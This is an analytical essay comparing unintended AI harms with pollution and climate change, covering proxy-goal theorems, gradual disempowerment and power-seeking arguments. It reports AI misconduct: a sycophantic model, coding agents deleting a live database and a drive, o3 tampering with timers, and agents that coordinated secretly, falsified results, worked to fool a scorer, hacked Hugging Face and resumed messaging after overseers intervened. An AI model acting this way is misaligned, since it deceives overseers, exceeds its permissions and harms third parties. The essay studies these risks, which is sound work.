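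The second result, their main theorem, gives two conditions under which people do lose, and without limit. The first is that, for any level of welfare u, however low, the states that are at least as good as u and possible with the available resources form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible with those resources or worse than u. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough. The machine will then eventually bring welfare down to u or below, whichever attributes its goal includes and whatever method it uses. Diminishing returns, as in the table, are one common reason the first condition holds.

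In the table, however, welfare never drops below 3.16, because the amount of clean air cannot fall below zero. Neth makes this objection in general form in a 2026 philosophy paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*. His example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, with a true value of x + y and a resource limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Neither good can go below zero, and the machine maximizes happiness alone, which produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, its total value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, the total rises slightly from 4.

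The result depends on how far the neglected good can fall. If beauty in this example could drop to −10, the machine would push it that low to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, and the total would be about −5.7. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any scale of value with a lowest point. Someone who thinks nothing could be worse than human extinction has such a scale, and a machine with a partial goal could still cause extinction.

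Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some good that the goal leaves out is now above its minimum and any state with that good at its minimum would be worse than the present. A machine that pursues such a goal to the end will leave people worse off than they were at the start, though the loss may be limited. The society in the table meets the condition, since its welfare starts at 4.24 and can be at most 3.16 without clean air. A society that started with one unit of each and let the other eight go to waste would not meet it, because a machine that maximized only output would raise its welfare from 2 to 3.16. People who defend early industrialization despite its smoke make much the same argument.

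Neither proof is about computers. Neth applies his to governments that maximize gross domestic product and to university departments that maximize the number of papers they publish. This is good evidence that the unintended harms of AI are the same in kind as the environmental harm humans already cause, because one account covers mills, governments and AI systems. It also suggests the same remedy for all of them, which is to count what the goal leaves out. But both proofs describe where a process ends up without showing how soon it gets there, and real companies and AI systems usually stop or change course well before then.

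### Attempts to limit side effects

AI researchers noticed the likeness to pollution early. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed "negative side effects" among the problems designers needed to solve. Their example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. They did not think designers could list everything a robot should leave alone, so they suggested penalizing it for changing its surroundings at all. They also wrote that avoiding side effects is only a stand-in for what people really want, which is to avoid negative externalities.

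Any such penalty needs a baseline to compare the world with. If the baseline is the world as the robot found it, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing things, such as by keeping someone from eating their lunch. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) instead used the world as it would have been if the AI system had never existed. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated a problem with this baseline in 2018, using a vase on a conveyor belt. A robot earns a reward for saving the vase from falling off the end, then puts it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot and so a broken vase counts as no impact. They avoided this by comparing the effect of each action with the effect of doing nothing at that step, and by penalizing the robot for making states of the world harder to reach.

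In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged can only help, because any gain in its score is then a real gain. They admit this is hard to do when the attributes are numerous and unknown. It would also be hard for people. No government has told industry to leave unchanged everything the law doesn't mention, since almost any factory would break that rule. Environmental law mostly limits particular substances, after someone has found out what they do.

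They also consider letting people change the machine's goal as they go. This works in the model if the machine wastes nothing, if people put into the goal whatever currently matters most for the resources it takes, and if the machine doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Neth replies that someone who could measure everything that matters, and how much it matters, would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest rule: stop when things get worse, then try a better goal. Even that requires people to notice in time, and he points out that the harm may appear late or have a cause other than the machine. Both problems also arise with climate change, where warming follows emissions by years and natural swings partly hide the trend.

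### What AI systems have damaged so far

The clearest recent case involved flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI had seen good test results and released the update even though a few testers said the model seemed slightly off. The company began withdrawing it three days later and said that the new reward had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. The training goal used users' approval as a proxy and gave too little weight to whether the answers were good for them.

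In a study published in 2025, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average over all users would have looked fine.

Agents that write and run code have also destroyed data outside their task. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. Later that year a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity asked it to clear a project's temporary files, and it erased an entire drive. Such accidents fit Russell's point only loosely, though people often cite them as examples of it. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, so his instructions covered the database. The Antigravity agent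 seems to have aimed a deletion command at the wrong folder, which makes it a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense.

In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When the task was to make a program faster, for example, the model sometimes tampered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no each time. The model could therefore describe what people wanted, but its training had rewarded the score, which left some of that out.

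All of this damage is far less than that caused by CFCs or coal, but it shows that leaving something out of a goal can cause harm in real systems. Developers corrected the GPT-4o case as the theory recommends, by noticing the harm and changing the goal.

### Companies as badly aligned machines

Some writers think misaligned optimizers have existed for centuries. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (BuzzFeed News, December 2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang starts from Elon Musk's scenario of an AI system that is built to pick strawberries and covers the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang used to wonder why a machine that clever would never ask whether this was a good idea, until he realized that corporations already behave this way. The people who run them can presumably ask the question, but capitalism does not reward them for it.

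Another science fiction writer, Stross, made the same comparison that month in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. A corporation has goals, the law treats it as a person, and it can replace any of its staff, much as a body replaces cells. Its stated goal may be to make cars or beer, but it must also bring in money to survive. Stross says a company generally makes money by pursuing its stated goal, but sometimes it tries to change its surroundings so that money comes in regardless, as when car makers lobby for laws that favour cars. He says companies are built to maximize returns to shareholders even if they "cook the planet" the shareholders live on. Boing Boing (2017), reporting on the talk, described companies as an example of what happens when people build machines to put one kind of growth above any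 moral consideration.

A company needs money to do anything else, so treating money as its purpose confuses a means with an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically how badly an agent can perform because of a small confusion of this sort. An agent earns a large reward for reaching its real goal, but must then wait a very long time before it can earn it again. If the reward is 1,000 and the whole cycle takes 500 steps, the agent averages 2 a step. If the designers leave nothing out of the goal but mistakenly add a reward of 50, one-twentieth of the full reward, for each step spent at a useful halfway point, the agent does best by staying there forever, like a charity that keeps raising funds and never spends them.

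Chiang concluded that the fear of superintelligent AI reveals something about the people who hold it, who imagine a machine as ruthless as their own companies. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander agreed that such an AI would resemble a company but rejected Chiang's conclusion. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he wrote, but nobody infers from this that such plants will never exist. Several of his readers replied that Chiang was only using AI to write about capitalism. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also says that the fears needn't reflect a real threat.

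Alexander is right that if companies with partial goals have already warmed the planet, that is a reason to take the danger from AI more seriously. One of his readers also objected that other economic systems have the same problem, and the Aral Sea supports this. From the 1960s on, Soviet planners trying to meet cotton targets diverted the rivers that fed it, and one of the world's largest lakes shrank to about a tenth of its size. No shareholder gained from this, but the planners, like a profit-seeking company, had a target that didn't include the lake.

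### Who needs the air

The people who work in companies, buy from them and own them all need clean air. To include this in the example with output and clean air, suppose every four units of output need at least one unit of clean air to keep the workers healthy. A company whose only goal is output will now stop at 8 units, because dirtier air would reduce its output. That leaves 2 units of clean air and welfare at 4.24. If machines that don't breathe replace the workers, the same company with the same goal goes on to 10 units, and welfare drops to 3.16. This is one reason some researchers worry that fully automated companies could use up resources that people need.

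For now, AI systems also depend on people to build their chips and run their power stations. Human staff are a weaker safeguard than the example suggests. Exxon's scientists needed the same air as everyone else, but the company kept selling oil despite their forecasts of warming. The shared need for air restrains a company when the harm is quick and reaches its own people, but does little to prevent harm that comes decades later or far away. Russell's ocean catalyst would quickly harm everyone, so a human board would refuse to use it even without a law against it, while a machine would refuse only if its goal or training gave it a reason to.

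In another respect, AI looks easier to correct than a market. Someone whose AI system misunderstands what they want often suffers first, as King Midas does in the story Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tell. The mill owner's smoke made other people ill, so he had little reason of his own to stop. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, partly because the people it flattered were its customers. This advantage disappears when the harm falls on strangers, as it did with coal.

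An AI system can also learn values that prices don't reflect. Clean air affects a company's accounts only if someone can charge for it, for example through a tax. A language model learns from a great deal of writing about clean air, and its developers can train it to take that writing into account. The training needn't be perfect. If the machine in the example maximizes √x + ½√a, so that it counts clean air at half its true worth, it stops at 8 units of output and welfare is 4.24, as with the workers. If it counts clean air at a tenth of its true worth, welfare is only 3.46. The form of the goal also matters. A machine that values each unit of air at a constant half unit of output will still use up all the air, because it counts every trade of air for output as a gain.

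Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, proposes that we stop giving machines fixed goals. His machines would be unsure what people want and would learn it from what people say, do and don't do. Such a machine would generally avoid changing things whose value it did not know. For example, it would treat an unbroken vase in a busy room as evidence that people had taken care not to break it. No market works like this, since a forest without a price has no value in a market, however long people have left it standing. But Russell lists serious problems with his proposal. People act against their own preferences, disagree with one another and change their minds, and a machine might learn to change their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

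Today's models are somewhere in between. Their developers train them with written principles and human ratings as well as task scores, but o3's answers to METR show that a model can describe what people value without acting on it. Developers, most of which are companies, also choose which values to teach. A company that profits from ignoring its air pollution has the same reason to leave clean air out of its model's goals.

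## Harms that many actors cause together

A company that doesn't account for the air pollution it causes usually does little damage on its own. Many such companies and their customers cause global warming together, and almost none of them could prevent it by changing only their own behaviour. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone use the effect of fossil fuels on the climate to illustrate how a technology can do harm even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. They think AI could also cause harm this way.

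Clarke and Whittlestone trace such harm to incentives, such as competition, that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. The same incentives contribute to accidents and misuse, so they treat structure mainly as a way to examine any risk. If they are right, Krueger's claim that most of the existential risk from AI is structural makes little sense. But one can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, and Clarke and Whittlestone accept that some risks involve no malice or incompetence.

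### The production web

Critch and Russell tell a story in which competition reshapes a whole economy. Technology companies sell software that advises managers, and the managers find it can do nearly all their work. Another product does the work of engineers and improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Prices fall, most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and life improves in almost every country.

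Some companies keep people in important roles on principle, but they can't match their rivals' prices, so they either automate or close. Automated companies also prefer to deal with one another, because human staff negotiate too slowly. Eventually a group of companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can meet all its own needs. Critch and Russell call this group the production web.

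In one scenario, companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their AI software learned by imitating human executives. At first they make things people want. But auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even their directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people manage to shut them down, which causes decades of hardship.

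Oxygen would run short last, because burning fossil fuels at today's rate would take several thousand years to use up a quarter of it. Farming already occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land, so people would notice a competitor for land long before they noticed a shortage of oxygen.

The story depends heavily on human-run companies dying out, which depends on how much faster automated companies grow. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the human-run one grows by 8% a year. If its automated rival grows by 10% a year, the human-run company still makes up 41% of their combined size after twenty years. If the rival grows by 30% a year, the human-run company makes up about 2%. Critch and Russell assume something closer to the second case, but they give no estimate. A law requiring human approval for certain decisions would slow every company in a country equally, but not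 their foreign competitors.

Critch and Russell argue that people could lose control of an industry they built. Their example is the fossil fuel industry, which they say is very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation in many countries. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and so have no choice but to defend the trees. The oil industry still needs workers and customers, but a company in the production web would need neither, so people could not restrain it by refusing to work for it or buy from it.

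### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the same thing could happen to governments and culture. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a way of life that left its followers unable to work or raise children would soon disappear.

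AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If a state gets most of its revenue from AI companies, it needs its citizens' work less and has less reason to listen to them, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue. If AI systems also replace police and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry that people in those jobs will refuse an order. AI systems might also produce most news and entertainment, and ideas that are bad for people could then spread without harming the systems that spread them.

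A loss of influence in one area would make losses in the others more likely. For example, people with less income have less influence on politicians, who might otherwise have passed laws to protect that income. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its developer, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each system with its developer's wishes would not be enough. They argue the loss would be global and permanent and could lead to extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

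### Small steps towards a large harm

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Many writers on AI picture it as a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this a decisive risk and contrasts it with an accumulative risk. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

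In her example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organize a joint response. Two or three of these problems alone might have been manageable.

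The harms that many actors cause together with AI only partly resemble those of greenhouse gases. Someone has to launch a cyberattack on purpose, whereas emissions warm the climate even if nobody intends harm. Emissions are also simple to add up. The UN climate panel's best estimate is that every trillion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, whatever the source, so governments can set a limit and track emissions against it. Propaganda, lost jobs and insecure software have no common unit, and their combined effect may be much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

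Banks are a better comparison, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses them as her main example in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. After decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures caused no alarm and didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves everywhere were low enough, a shock could bring down many banks at once. A society that waits for an accident before it regulates AI could make the same mistake, because the accidents might stay small until it is too late. Vredenburgh recommends something like the stress tests that central banks introduced after the 2008 crisis, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

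Vredenburgh also explains why caution is hard to apply one step at a time. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose each new AI system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator judging one system alone will probably approve it, since the risk is tiny and the benefits may be large. But if companies release 1,000 such systems and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge one release or all of them. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, because they have thought mostly about the near term on climate change.

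The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), covers both sudden and cumulative harm. He asks whether some technology might almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world had far stronger policing or global government than it has now. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He sorts the possibilities by why people would use the technology:

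| Type | Bostrom's example | Why devastation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | People think the benefits outweigh the risk, and they are wrong |
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want mass destruction |
| 2a | A country that launches its nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do enormous harm |
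| 2b | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 °C | Very many actors each gain by doing slight harm |

Bostrom imagined global warming worse than the real one because he doubted that the forecast warming would cause devastation on this scale. The production web belongs mostly in Type 2b, since each company that automates adds a little to the harm and gains by automating. The race to build the most capable systems is closer to Type 2a. Bostrom's nearest historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had found a 1% chance that it would, and needed ten years to settle the question, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Neither side would have wanted the harm, but their fear of each other would have made it more likely.

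### How many contributors there are

Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who contrasts nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, with climate change, which results from "the choices of everyone in the world". AI has some features of each.

More than eight billion people contribute to greenhouse gas emissions, though very unequally. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated in *Nature Sustainability* in 2022 that the highest-emitting 10% of people caused 48% of global emissions in 2019, and the lowest-emitting 50% caused 12%. By contrast, the strongest public AI models in December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A broader count would include the 16 companies that signed the frontier AI safety commitments governments arranged in Seoul in May 2024. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) also describes leading AI research as controlled by a few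 large technology firms, with support from banks, universities and governments.

These companies depend on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips they use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. No single supplier has comparable control over fossil fuels, because many countries have coal, and burning it takes no advanced equipment.

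But comparing eight billion people with three companies exaggerates the contrast, because the people are users of fossil fuels and the companies are makers of AI. Fossil fuels also have relatively few makers. The research group InfluenceMap found in its 2025 *Carbon Majors* report that the products of 36 companies accounted for half of the CO2 from fossil fuels and cement in 2023. And AI also has many users, more than a billion by late 2026. It still has fewer makers than fossil fuels do, but the difference is much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

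Whom governments need to influence also depends on the harm they want to prevent. If a new model is dangerous in itself, they need to influence only the few companies that could build it. If the danger comes from millions of employers replacing staff with AI, as in gradual disempowerment, those employers make most of the decisions. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control of the most advanced systems, as with nuclear weapons, and a network of separate bodies to watch for accumulating harm in each part of society.

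### Rivalry and open-weight models

Companies can have an incentive to do harm even when there are only a few of them. Suppose that a risky step earns a company 10 and causes 24 in damage, shared equally among the companies in the market. With two companies, each would bear 12 of the damage from its own step, so neither takes it. With three, each would bear only 8, so all of them take it, and each gains 10 but loses 24 from all three steps. If most of the damage falls on the public instead, even a single company has a reason to take the step.

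Small groups have a better chance of reaching an agreement and noticing when someone breaks it. The history of CFCs supports this. In the 1980s DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. It publicly backed international limits in 1986, the year before the Montreal Protocol, and had substitutes to develop and sell. But AI companies have no such safer product to switch to, and governments see AI, unlike refrigerants, as a source of military and economic strength.

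In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that coordination should still be fairly easy. Few states and companies lead in AI, and they will deal with one another repeatedly, so each can respond if another breaks an agreement. He also expects AI to help them negotiate. But in trying to make the best case against his own view, he says that one country would have to inspect another's training data and code to be sure that its AI system would keep a promise, and the other might refuse for fear of losing its secrets. Governments can count chips and see large data centres, but they can't tell from these what a system will do.

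Open-weight models make agreements among the leading companies less useful. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Each tonne of coal has to be mined, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American ones. American companies use them too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied a lot on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

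A lag of some months before a model can spread gives people time to find dangers that only the most capable systems pose. The lag hardly matters for gradual disempowerment, since an employer who wants to replace staff needs only a model that is good enough. Running models for a whole economy still takes a great many chips, so governments would keep some control through the few suppliers. The small number of companies therefore makes the race to build new systems easier to govern than emissions, but it helps much less with governing how everyone else uses those systems.

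### Whether people could recover lost influence

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital, and well-aligned systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them. He expects ownership to become much more concentrated, so most people could lose influence while a few kept it. But he does not see why the heads of the leading states and companies would give up their power when truthful AI systems could warn them. He guesses that, if developers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

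In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that property and taxes are only as secure as the state that enforces them, and that people at the top of an institution often serve it more than they direct it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government uses them. Another reader objected that British kings lost their power through open conflict, not through a slow decline that nobody noticed. Parliament fought a war with Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II's opponents later drove him from the throne. The king's position shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that people would let this happen to them without resisting.

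A possible remedy is to give everyone a personal AI system that represents their interests. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit thinks this would help only somewhat. Companies and governments would have AI systems too, and could afford more powerful ones. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit its lawyers, who are only human, but a cheap AI system would probably lose to an expensive one. A company could also coordinate its systems more easily than millions of people with different aims could coordinate theirs. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state that works to protect its citizens' influence.

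One reader of that post asked why companies would do things catastrophic for their own shareholders. Fossil fuels suggest an answer. People whose pensions include oil shares also have to live in a warmer climate, but selling their shares would barely affect the warming, so they can go along with a harm each would rather avoid. This explanation is less convincing if the harm is their own death within a few years, since they would then have far more reason to act together.

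Davidson also thinks that a slow loss would give people time to understand the problem and respond. Jedlička objects that writers on gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. In their scenarios, each change makes the next one worse. He argues that new technologies have often provoked resistance that changed their course, and cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He expects Europe, China and the United States to respond differently, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely. He admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that people whose jobs depend on AI may organize to defend it.

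The writers' strike won limits on how studios could use AI because studios still needed writers. If AI could do the work equally well, a strike would cost the studios little. People who lose influence to AI would therefore also lose the means to get it back, which is the best reason to think that a gradual loss could become permanent. Climate change has no close equivalent. Workers can still strike for lower emissions as the damage grows, because a warmer planet does not make their work unnecessary.

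People would have the most power to prevent this harm early on, while employers and governments still needed them, but at that stage the harm would be small and easy to doubt. Climate change also developed slowly, and decades of warnings have not stopped it.

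## When the cause of harm can plan and resist correction

The best-known argument that AI could cause a different kind of harm is that an AI system might itself resist correction. Oil companies have defended fossil fuels for decades, but carbon dioxide does nothing to stay in the air. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable AI system with the wrong goals might be. He calls the damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown passive, but says people would have an adversarial relationship with a power-seeking AI system they had lost control of.

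A homeowner who fits stronger shutters will lose fewer windows in the next storm, because the storm doesn't change in response to them. A burglar might see the shutters and try the back door instead, so how much a precaution helps against him depends on how he responds to it.

### The argument in four steps

Carlsmith's contrast depends on a chain of claims:

1. Some AI systems will make plans, using a fairly accurate picture of the world that includes people and how they might respond.
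2. Gaining and keeping control of resources helps with almost any goal.
3. Some of these systems will have goals that people do not share.
4. Those systems will therefore seek control and work around attempts to stop them, so the harm will adapt to the response.

Carlsmith's six-step argument ends with an existential catastrophe by 2070. He put the chance of this at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The last two steps concern how much power people would lose and how bad that would be. A harm could differ in kind from pollution without being nearly that severe.

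He focuses on power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources and control because they help with almost any goal. A system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of damage, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to take that power away. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain such a system in time.

### Whether AI systems will plan

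Carlsmith defines planning as using a model of the world to choose actions that achieve a goal. A thermostat or a forest fire doesn't do this. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does, but its model covers only the board. To be dangerous in his sense, a system would also need to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and use that prediction in its plans.

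He gives several reasons why companies might not build such systems. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to need this kind of planning, specialized programs may be cheaper, and the danger is a reason to avoid it. But planning is useful for many jobs, and it might develop as a by-product of training a system to do something else. In 2021 he thought existing systems lacked either planning or a broad enough picture of the world. Since then, companies have built agents that carry out long software jobs, so the objection that nobody would want a planning system is now much weaker.

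Such agents may not have goals at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that many arguments in this area treat AI agents as having goals and optimizing for them, which may not be obvious. An agent might take a series of useful steps that don't all serve a single goal. Carlsmith requires only that people can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a planner, not that a goal is written down somewhere inside it. Experiments and incidents can help to settle whether such predictions work.

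### Whether control helps with most goals

Money is useful whether someone wants to cure a disease, win an election or collect stamps. In 2012 Bostrom stated a general version of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Thorstad thinks this combines claims that need separate arguments, and that the argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim. His comparison with money shows how far apart they are:

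| Claim | What it means for AI | A similar claim about money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would help achieve a wide range of goals | Money helps most people do what they want |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power | Most people try to earn money |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would ruin everyone else to get money |

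Thorstad says he would find the money in a bank useful but wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI agent with several goals might hold back from taking useful resources for similar reasons.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI agents would seek power. In the best-known result, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many ways of assigning values to states favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down or stay on, and if it stays on it can reach any of three other states. Suppose it gives the four states different values and cares only about where it ends up. Four values can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest value in six of them. An agent with values picked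 at random would therefore avoid shutdown three times out of four, and more often if staying on offered more possibilities.

Thorstad objects that the result is too easy to reverse. Suppose the designers add a place called Dreamland, with 1,000 states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and no way to leave. By the same count, about 99.6% of randomly chosen agents would go there, which would end the danger. If a clever agent would treat these nearly identical states as one, then counting states was never a good way to predict its behaviour.

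He also objects to treating an agent's values as though they were drawn at random. A person who helps an old woman across the road could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of rearranging that person's values would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean the woman was lucky to escape one. The person's upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and an AI system's training could do the same.

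Even an agent that keeps its options open may have no reason to disempower people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to deal with.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that almost any capable AI system would try to take over the world, but they affect Carlsmith's contrast between passive and adversarial harm much less. A burglar who wants only a television still looks for an unlocked window. Similarly, an AI system with limited goals could cause harm that adapts to safeguards if it treats them as obstacles to what it is doing.

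### Whether some systems will have goals people do not share

Developers often train a system on a proxy goal, and a system can also learn the wrong goal even when the training is good. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. A developer may not notice such a mistake, because nobody can yet reliably determine a system's goals from its inner workings.

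Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will grow large enough to matter. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but do little harm. He also thinks the simple systems in these experiments are a poor guide to language models, which have learned a great deal about what people value. As an illustration, he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o's answer was no, and it included sensible moral reasons.

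But OpenAI's o3 could also describe what its users wanted, and it cheated anyway. Developers do choose much of what their systems learn, whereas chimpanzees, as Carlsmith notes, did nothing to steer human evolution. This gives people an advantage if training makes a system act on the values it can describe. A few weeks after Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did something that many of them had recognized as outside their task.

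### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

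METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the agents' reasons. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They could not read it all, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to search and classify the material, and they warn that the model's output was often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report.

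The agents planned. Many believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating, so they spent days working on ways to deceive it. One agent divided the work into projects and handed out hundreds of assignments. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results, although the cases METR found were small tests. The check the agents were trying to beat did not exist, and by METR's account, they could have earned full marks within hours by submitting answers they had already worked out.

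The agents also sought access and resources as a means to something else, as instrumental convergence would predict. METR's software classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared equipment or passwords. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

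The agents generally knew they had no permission to do this. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none did. The agents' behavior is a problem for Thorstad's use of GPT-4o's answer, since they could also explain what was wrong with the plan. But it supports his distinction between ordinary and catastrophic goals, because they were trying to pass a test and showed no interest in ruling people.

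Many agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that the others could learn from the result. This contradicts the common prediction that agents will avoid ending their own runs because survival helps with almost any goal. One agent noted that its own chance of passing was already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that values survival only as a means can give it up when it is no longer useful. But an agent that will sacrifice itself for a group of other agents is not easier to control, so this finding offers little reassurance to people who plan to rely on an off switch.

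### How the agents responded when people intervened

Carlsmith's argument is mainly about what happens after someone tries to stop the harm, and on that point the record is mixed. In June, agents were leaving messages for one another. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system they were using and erased the messages. By 8 July new agents were exchanging messages again. They seem to have hit on the idea independently, rather than through any earlier preparation for a setback, since the agent that set up the busiest message board did not know that another already existed.

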